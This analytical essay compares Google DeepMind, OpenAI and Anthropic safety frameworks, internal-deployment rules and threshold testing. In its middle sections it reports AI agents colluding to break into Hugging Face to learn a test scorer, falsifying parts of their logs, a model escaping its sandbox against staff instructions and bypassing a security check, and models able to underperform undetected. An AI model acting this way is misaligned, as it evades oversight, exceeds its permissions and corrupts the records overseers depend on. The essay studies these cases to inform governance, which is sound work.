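7. After release, Google updates the assessment as it learns of incidents, and sends material changes to the safety case back to the same body.

Google fully reassesses an updated model only if the model has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier argument. Google may also skip the assessment for a small private release if the governance body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached the threshold.

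The approval rule once had a much larger gap, because version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required the safety case only before "general availability". Google defined this as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses, so a preview could reach many people before the safety case was due. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the rule to all external deployments. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the rule would also cover large-scale internal use of models past the research thresholds.

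Google has published less about who makes the decisions. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, but the next two versions refer only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of the GovAI team, objects that the framework does not specify who is responsible for which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also objects that the framework provides for consulting outside experts only "as needed", without specifying when Google will do so or what it will show them.

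The fifth step contains a kind of competitor clause. Staff may consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release adds less risk. OpenAI has to announce publicly when it lowers its requirements because of a rival, but Google has not promised to do so.

### Lower thresholds in 2026

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which concern "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A model that reaches a TCL needs its own risk assessment and approval before release, but not a safety case. TCLs are separate from alert thresholds, which only indicate that a model may be near a CCL.

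The first TCL covers CBRN weapons and differs from the corresponding CCL only in the scale of harm. The GovAI critic welcomes the earlier trigger but points out that Google has not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same model has reached the CCL, and only the one who thought it had would ask for a safety case.

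The second TCL concerns a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The critic calls this definition vague and says this TCL is arguably the most important one to get right.

In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the same description defined a CCL, the first of two for models that might deceive their developers. By September 2025 Google called both CCLs illustrative and set no conditions for accepting the risk, so the first gained some force when it became a TCL. But Google now classifies a model that might escape human control under significant harm, and it has dropped the second level, which covered models so stealthy that monitoring their reasoning no longer works.

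### What each version says about pausing

| Version | Text on holding development | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | If safeguards are not ready, Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" | A duty, with an alternative |
| 2.0, February 2025 | If available safeguards may not be enough, the response plan "may involve" holding deployment or development | An option |
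| 3.0, September 2025 | None | Absent |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | Absent |

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* applied the rule early, when a model passed the warning tests and before it reached a CCL. The rule was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security or went into use without appropriate safeguards. Instead of pausing, Google could do something as mild as designing a more precise test, although this was supposed to serve the same purpose. Google had not yet decided which security levels applied to which CCLs, so outsiders could not have told whether a pause was due.

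The tests had a fixed schedule, which later versions dropped. Google aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six from the CCL. The margin was the same size as the interval, which left no extra time to finish the tests. If a model at 1 unit of effective compute gave no warning, the CCL was above 6 units, and the next test came at 6. If the CCL was at 6.1, training could pass it while evaluators were still scoring the results. Anthropic's first policy used the same margin but tested after every fourfold rise, which left time to finish.

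In version 2.0 the hold became one possible item in a response plan. By September 2025 it had been removed. Flynn and colleagues announced version 3.0 as the company's most comprehensive approach yet and did not mention the removal.

The remaining text lists conditions under which a model counts as acceptable "for further development or deployment". If the model has reached a CCL, its weights must have the recommended level of security, or Google must consider the existing security adequate for another reason. For example, the security may match what other developers give similar models, or the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the risks. Google introduced these conditions in version 3.0 with the words "for example", which left room for others. It deleted those words in version 3.1, so the list now looks complete.

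If a model meets none of the conditions, further training is by implication unacceptable. This reading would explain why METR's December 2025 count included Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development. But Google does not say that it would stop training, who would order the stop, or what would have to change before training resumed. The duty to stop is only implied, and a company under pressure could decline to draw that inference.

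The timing of the tests weakens the implied duty further. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment only before the first external deployment. Google examines some checkpoints for a material rise in ability, typically after a round of post-training, and may run its warning tests more often if progress is fast. No rule requires it to test during a long pretraining run, so a model could acquire a dangerous ability early in training and finish the run before anyone checked whether the security was sufficient. A licence that borrowed Google's security condition would also need to set a deadline for testing.

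Google had not publicly invoked any such rule by the beginning of September 2026, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses in training.

### Security that only works if rivals adopt it

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls the protection of model weights a "collective-action problem", because one developer's security benefits society much less if others don't match it. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google therefore wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar. It removed that sentence in version 3.0, but kept the claim that its precautions would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection.

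Invented numbers can show how strong the claim is. Suppose three companies each hold a model past the same threshold, and each has a 10% chance a year of having its weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 27%. If only Google cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 20%. If all three do so, it falls to about 3%. Google acting alone therefore achieves less than a third of the reduction that all three would achieve together, and even less if thieves who fail at Google try a rival instead.

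The calculation changes when only Google has such a model, because the whole risk then depends on Google's security, and cutting that risk from 10% to 1% is a full tenfold reduction. The argument also covers only theft by people who could get the same thing elsewhere. Strong security also makes it harder for outsiders to tamper with a model and for the model to copy itself out, as Google acknowledges, and those benefits do not depend on what rivals do.

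Google has nonetheless written the argument into its conditions. It may treat its security as adequate if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to comparable models. It does not say whether this means the best of them, the average or the worst. If every developer had this clause and compared itself with its weakest rival, none would ever have to improve. At the highest threshold, for models that automate AI research, Google recommends Level 4 but stresses that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Anthropic likewise says it cannot guarantee the safety of such systems by itself.

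Both companies have thus concluded that precautions at the top level need a rule that applies to every developer. A licence could provide one by requiring the same security level of all developers at a given threshold, which would make the comparison with rivals unnecessary within participating countries. The newsletter issue *Framework for frontier AI and dawning of a new age* quotes a proposal for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of American stockbrokers. Industry would pay most of the cost, including the computing power for large-scale tests.

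### Warnings from Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Google's models reached alert thresholds several times in 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, records that Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for cyberattacks. Deep Think, whose model card (2025) is dated 1 August, also set off the alert for CBRN weapons. At first Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold itself, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not. When it is uncertain in this way, Google labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards accordingly, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

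Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, though it set off the cyberattack alert again. To help it interpret such results, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate. Evaluators then gave the model hard hacking challenges to judge how much it would save a real attacker. It solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google judged that these results fell short of the CCL and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

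The biology result is more awkward, because Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert that Deep Think had, although it did better than Deep Think on one part of LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory knowledge, and about equally well on a virology test. Google had changed the threshold in between. Until September 2025 it covered significant help that substantially increased a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. The new threshold covers help that would add expected harm on a severe scale, which Google considers better "calibrated to real world harm".

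Google had evidence for its judgment. Its own experts found that the model mostly saved time by summarising public information, and outside testers found that it gave people with little training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared beginners who had access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with beginners who had only the internet. It kept the biological safeguards as a precaution, so the change of definition had little practical effect. But when a developer redefines a threshold two months before it assesses a stronger model, and then reports that the warning no longer applies, outsiders cannot tell how much of the better result is due to the model rather than the new definition. A licensing authority could avoid this problem by requiring results under both the old and the new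 definition whenever a threshold changes.

### The missing model card

Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety results. Fortune said this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and internationally. At the Seoul summit, for instance, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing".

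That does not address the critics' complaint. They had shown that nobody outside Google could see the test results while people were already using the model, but not that Google had skipped the tests. By 9 May Google had published a card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which explained that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The report and the safety case were therefore both due only at general availability, after the model had reached users as a preview. Google later extended the safety case to all external deployments, so approval now covers previews, but the framework still sets no deadline for publication. If Google finds that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it only "aims" to share information with the authorities.

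### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's next large release was more cautious. On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that the first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who got the model without its usual guardrails. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

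OpenAI had restricted Astra's hacking features in much the same way four weeks earlier. In both cases the company lowered the risk by choosing who got access. Google's framework allows for this, because it considers how large and how private a release is when judging the remaining risk. Restricting access this way depends heavily on vetting, because a user without guardrails can use the model's full abilities.

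Google published its documentation faster than in 2025. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October and runs to more than 90 pages. It assesses the model against both CCLs and TCLs, the terms used in version 3.1, so that version was evidently still in use. It also covers independent outside testing and the possibility that the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Google found that Argon was automating some parts of AI research with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. If that is right, Argon is below the acceleration threshold, which requires AI progress as a whole to have sped up substantially.

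## Which conditions apply to a model used only inside the company?

Google's use of Argon in its own research falls between training and release, the two stages that most rules for frontier models cover. Some models are only ever used internally. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company used Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and for multi-step work that a model does on its own. A rule that took effect at release would not have applied to Model 2.

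METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, both warned about this gap in 2025. METR argued that tests held just before release come too late to prevent theft, misuse by employees or harm that a model causes by itself. Apollo was more concerned that a company using its models to automate AI research could speed up its own progress without outsiders noticing, and that a model with the wrong goals could then influence its successors. In 2025 these were mostly arguments about future systems, but a real case occurred in the summer of 2026.

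### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. By 8 July it had started tens of thousands of agents (running copies of a model that can take actions on a computer) on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI later explained that it had reduced the safeguards to see everything the models could do. It relied on isolation instead. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no way to reach the internet.

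About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They began to attack Hugging Face on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. The attack died down the next day, after many of the runs had ended. By then the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

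Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR traced the attack to faulty tasks in ExploitGym. Some were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw, so agents given those tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer accept a false success. They could soon produce the correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a check of the agents' work records.

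The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assignments and joined it anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the rest. METR judged that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Testing one copy of a model at a time may therefore underestimate what the copies running in the company's data centres can do together.

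METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. The rate is low, but monitoring and later investigations depend on those records.

METR's account is the best independent one, though it has limits. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over several visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and METR says it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It admitted keeping in mind, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings.

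### The protections that were missing

When the isolation failed, OpenAI had few other protections, because it had turned down the models' safeguards and was not monitoring the model that escaped. There had also been an early sign of trouble on 4 July, when an internal service that the agents used became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began to treat this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures. The agents later communicated through the same service. Staff may not have understood on 5 July what the models were doing, but three days later the company launched a very large hacking test in the same environment.

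The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Some days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", stopped some of its training and brought in the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood. Anthropic had similar cases among its models that summer.

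None of the conditions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework clearly applied to the test. The release conditions did not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI was never going to release it. The duty to halt development did not apply either, because the company had not found any model to be Critical. The nearest condition was the requirement for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, since GPT-5.6 Sol was at High in hacking. OpenAI was certainly operating at a large scale, with tens of thousands of agents. But it was testing them in what it thought was an isolated environment, and a company can reasonably say that a test is not a deployment. A condition on internal use has to cover evaluations explicitly, or it will miss the tests in which developers deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

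### A model that misbehaved in ordinary use

A few days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described trouble in everyday internal use. OpenAI had built a model to work unattended for very long periods and had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. The company gave a limited number of staff access to the model under monitoring. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

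OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries cite the method, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced while another company was testing it. The leak itself was harmless, and OpenAI might have been glad to publish the method anyway. But it shows that a model the company has never released can have irreversible effects outside the company.

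In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and got round a security check that blocked it. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so controls that checked one action at a time missed the pattern. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not predicted any of this. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company restored limited access.

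OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low severity. This included cases where the model tried, without good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments and failed. An outside regulator might have rated those attempts as more severe.

### What the three frameworks require

All three companies now have some rule about internal use, but the rules differ in what triggers them and in whether the company must do anything beforehand.

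| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 edition | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the rule | A model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any the company has analysed publicly | Large-scale internal deployment of a model at High in hacking, or any model at Critical | High-risk internal deployment of a model that can accelerate or automate AI research, or that is stealthy enough to threaten human control |
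| What the company must do | Publish an analysis | Have safeguards against a misaligned model; at Critical, halt development until it has specified safeguards | Approve a safety case, or a lesser risk assessment at the stealth level |
| When | Within 30 days of recognising the risk | For the large-scale deployment; at Critical, during development | Before the high-risk deployment |
| What may go ahead without it | Internal use | Small-scale use and, arguably, tests | Further training, and internal use that is not high-risk |

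Google's rule looks the strictest because a governance body has to accept the risk before the model is put to work. But the rule depends on Google knowing that the model has reached the threshold, and a model that Google never released would never be due for a full assessment. For the research thresholds, Google may draw on what it knows about how much its own researchers have sped up, which is sensible because it can observe their progress every day. However, Google would then notice the acceleration only after the model had begun to cause it, and the safety case was meant to come before that.

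Anthropic's rule reliably produces information. Without the company's Risk Report of August 2026, outsiders would probably not have heard of Model 2. In that report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. In an earlier risk report, on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had put the overall risk at "very low" but higher than before, and said that it would need to work faster on precautions to keep the risk very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but came to approve of them because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. This praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst. A report can also only inform people about a model that staff are already using, whereas Anthropic's voluntary 14-day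 wait is closer to a real gate.

The three frameworks are weakest on misuse by insiders. Google states that its safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment", and OpenAI's framework likewise ties them to external deployment at the High level. The companies have a plausible reason, because a few thousand identifiable employees are less of a danger than hundreds of millions of anonymous users. Yet a developer's internal users may be more numerous, and less closely supervised, than this suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a passage in the August report that most coverage had overlooked. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Over eleven months, 133 million chats amount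 to roughly 400,000 a day. Contractors are neither customers nor ordinary staff, so a rule that separates internal from external use has to specify which category includes them.

Other developers had done less. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported that it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, although it logged what its staff asked its models and kept the records for at least 30 days. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had formal requirements, but they were looser than those for release. OpenAI answered by pointing to its rule for Critical models. No law had prompted these arrangements. Even OpenAI's later companion document for legal requirements provides only that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

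### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a scheme that treats internal deployment as a separate stage. A model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
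| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI uses four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), restricting what it can reach (containment), blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. It uses all four throughout, so that if one fails another may limit the damage, but it changes the emphasis. During research it relies more on containment because it considers alignment alone not yet dependable enough to prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training. They also take an enormous number of actions that no person reviews individually, and researchers sometimes run them in larger groups than any customer would. OpenAI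 gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow.

OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of that isolation. It monitors all of the models' output. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts the security staff and stops the work. OpenAI also built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no way to stop.

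An incident on 20 September shows why the automatic stop matters. An agent in training got a limited connection to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The 35 seconds matter little compared with that delay. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two more barriers. This was less than three weeks after it had released Astra on the basis of its improved safeguards, so the barriers it had built since July were still incomplete. However, the monitoring worked this time, and OpenAI found the problem itself.

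OpenAI describes the step from research to internal deployment as a large change in risk. Outside the isolated research environment, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack conversations, source code and infrastructure, so a mistake or an act of sabotage would directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its models. Before deploying a model internally, the company tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, for example through its written reasoning. Some tests check for known failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real programming sessions to see how the new model would behave.

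Once staff have the model, a further system checks risky actions in OpenAI's programming tool and refers them back to the person in charge. OpenAI generally requires this check but allows some exceptions. Monitors look especially for models sending confidential data where it should not go. OpenAI also runs its filters against hacking and biological weapons internally, configured as they are for the public, which is more than its Preparedness Framework requires. Before release, staff review the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

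The November scheme has two advantages over the rules in the three frameworks. It covers tests as well as everyday use, so the July experiment would clearly have fallen within the research stage. It also applies to frontier models generally, so protections are required even if the company has not established that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its weakness is that OpenAI conducts the reviews, and no outsider has to agree that a model is ready to leave isolation.

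Some outside scrutiny has begun. Two days before it published the scheme, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four organisations work on its premises. A team of six from Apollo, one of the four, will spend four months testing several claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Apollo will be able to publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but objected that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

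### Would a gate on internal use slow safety research?

A developer can object that safety researchers are internal users too. They need early access to the most capable models, sometimes with the safeguards off, and they learn nothing about a model while they wait for a permit. OpenAI's experience with the long-running model supports this objection. The company tested the model before giving it to staff, but the tests missed the failures that turned up in use. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that some limited deployment is necessary to find out what to test for. A rule that required proof of safety before anyone used the model would have prevented the internal use that gave the best evidence about its safety.

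But the same episode is a good argument for a gate. OpenAI learned safely because it had restricted the model to a small number of users, monitored them, and could withdraw access. In the July test it had neither the monitoring nor a working barrier, and it learned from an incident that harmed Hugging Face. A sensible condition would let a company begin small and require more evidence as the agents increase in number and gain access to more systems. Most safety research could then start at once, because much of it can be done in isolation.

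Regulators could also exempt safety work or prioritise it, as OpenAI did in August when it moved safety research to its secured systems ahead of other work. Developers can easily limit access to models without safeguards to researchers with a stated need, for a set time, and Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it already did this. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similar, but it specifies what is restricted rather than what is exempt, delaying only the use of a new model to improve future ones.

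An exemption based on purpose would be hard to police, however. When OpenAI taught its long-running model to remember instructions over many hours, the model became less likely to break the rules and also better at long tasks. Most companies could describe much of their ordinary research as safety work on the same grounds. An inspector can more easily check how many agents are running, what they can access and who is watching them than decide what the research is for.

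## Can an outside body tell when a threshold has been crossed?

An inspector can count agents and check access lists, but most conditions in the three frameworks depend on a harder judgment about what a model can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could not say for certain whether they had, even after reading the confidential version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other private data.

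### What the threshold describes and what the test measures

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if its help would enable someone with basic relevant training to create a known threat, and if that help is meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI links this ability to more frequent terrorist attacks by groups without state backing. Nobody can test for this ability directly, because the test would consist of novices making weapons.

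Evaluators test for the threshold indirectly. They ask the model written questions about dangerous biology and compare its answers with experts' answers, as METR describes in its comparison of company policies. They also use public tests of laboratory knowledge, measure how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model can automate, and run trials in which novices work with and without it. To judge from these results whether the model has crossed the threshold, they have to assume that good written answers would help someone in a laboratory, and that a person who drafts a better plan could also carry it out.

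OpenAI gives priority to biology tests because biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones. It also assumes that the results can serve as the indicator for both, so a model that was strong in chemistry but ordinary in biology might go unnoticed.

Even a trial with real people gives an imprecise answer. Given the margins of error in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the improvement could have been as small as 1.3-fold (50% against 38%) or as large as 6.3-fold (76% against 12%). The company's limit was 2.8-fold, so neither a regulator who had to prove that the model was over the limit nor a company that had to prove it was under could have done so.

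Hacking tests are more realistic, because evaluators can let the model attack a copy of a program and see whether the attack works. The wording of the threshold still leaves room for argument. To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model must produce working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". When OpenAI tested Astra, experts directed it at a browser and an operating system, and the framework doesn't specify whether choosing the target counts as intervention. OpenAI worries that a single attacker could break into military or industrial systems. That risk also depends on how quickly defenders repair their software, which no test of the model can measure.

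The companies do not agree on the threshold either. In late 2025, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerned people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, while G42's concerned someone with only introductory biology. Microsoft had a High level for helping people with a science education and a Critical level for helping people with little skill. Google DeepMind compared the added harm with a world without generative AI. The same trial could therefore put a model over one company's threshold and under another's, even if both companies applied their thresholds correctly. An outside body would first have to decide which people it is worried about and what to compare the model's help with.

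Tests also stop distinguishing better models from worse ones once both solve nearly every task. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the 186-page document, notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because models now solved nearly every task in its best task-based tests. OpenAI had the same problem when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, and had to build a harder test.

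### Judging a model before it exists

At release, evaluators have a finished model with fixed weights, and they know which product it will run in and which safeguards will surround it. A condition on training concerns a model that nobody has made yet, so a regulator has to rely on forecasts, tests of checkpoints, and the amount of computing power the developer plans to use.

Computing power is the easiest measure to check in advance, because a large run needs a known number of chips for a known time. But it predicts a model's abilities poorly, and it has become less reliable now that developers can improve a model without a major new run. A regulator can use computing power to decide which runs deserve attention, but not to show that a run will cross a threshold.

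Forecasts address the right question, but they have a weak record, as OpenAI's late discovery of Astra's hacking ability showed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of the company's case that relevant abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

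Checkpoints are the best evidence, since evaluators can test them like any other model. But a dangerous checkpoint can already be stolen by the time evaluators test it. A checkpoint from pretraining also hasn't had the reinforcement learning that will make it more capable, so evaluators have to estimate what the rest of the training will add. Testing is also slow. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint one month into a three-month run, and the assessment takes another month, which was Anthropic's target under its old policy. If training continues during the assessment, the results arrive when the run is two-thirds finished.

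A regulator could avoid some of this by checking, before training, whether the developer's security would be good enough for the most dangerous model the run could plausibly produce. The regulator cannot know at that point what the model will be able to do, so the check still requires a forecast, but the forecast can be rough as long as it is pessimistic enough.

### From "has crossed" to "cannot rule out"

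If a rule takes effect only when a model "has crossed" a threshold, the company carries on as before when the evidence is unclear. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, unclear cases count as crossings, and the company has to show that the model is below the threshold to avoid the extra precautions. In 2025 and 2026 the companies moved towards the second kind of rule, to varying degrees.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, so in May 2025 it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model needed them.

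OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In the July 2025 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards anyway. It had already described deep research, an earlier tool, as "on the cusp" of that threshold when tested without its safeguards. The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to resolve doubt this way, so the company could have decided differently for the next model.

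Both standards applied to Astra. OpenAI's doubt in August 2026 was enough for precautions, but on the reading most favourable to the company, only a firm conclusion could stop development, and it was up to OpenAI to reach one.

A developer that must rule out a danger has a reason to build better tests, because a vague result costs it money. If the authority must prove the danger instead, the developer gains from vague results, and it also holds most of the evidence. The difference would have mattered for METR's finding in November that a crossing was plausible. That finding would be enough to require the next precautions only if doubt counts as a crossing.

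The standard matters more when a model may hide what it can do. OpenAI lists two responses to a model that might underperform on purpose: find a testing method that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Evaluators found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, so the second response may become the usual one.

A regulator that strictly required developers to rule out a threshold crossing before training would forbid every large run, because nobody can rule anything out about a model that does not exist. The requirement could work at checkpoints, where the developer would have to show that the model will stay below the threshold until the next test. But as tests become less informative, nobody will be able to rule out a crossing. The threshold will then no longer distinguish between models, and its precautions will become permanent. This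 has more or less happened at Anthropic with known biological weapons, for which it now keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in place.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' written policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

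Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified the capability at which it would pause development. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development seems more generous, but METR checked only whether a policy contained such a condition, while Stelling and colleagues looked for one precise enough to apply.

Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined only the framework's text in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, sorting what it demands, encourages, discourages or merely allows. They found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of the risks in a standard catalogue, and that it lets OpenAI's chief executive release models with more dangerous abilities. The framework does require a halt at Critical, which may make the title seem too strong,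 but the company's own leaders largely decide when the halt begins and ends, as the Astra case showed. OpenAI did add safeguards for Astra, however, which an analysis of the text alone could not have predicted.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also considers what companies do. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which includes companies' plans for controlling systems more capable than people. All three assessments predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's handling of Astra, so their results apply to the frameworks of 2025.

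### What METR found when it checked Anthropic's conclusions

A reviewer with access to a company's evidence can ask whether the company is right about its models, which is a more useful question. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic, and has mostly agreed with the company's conclusions while finding its arguments for them inadequate.

The clearest example is the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, to which METR (2026) objected. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could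 automate it fully.

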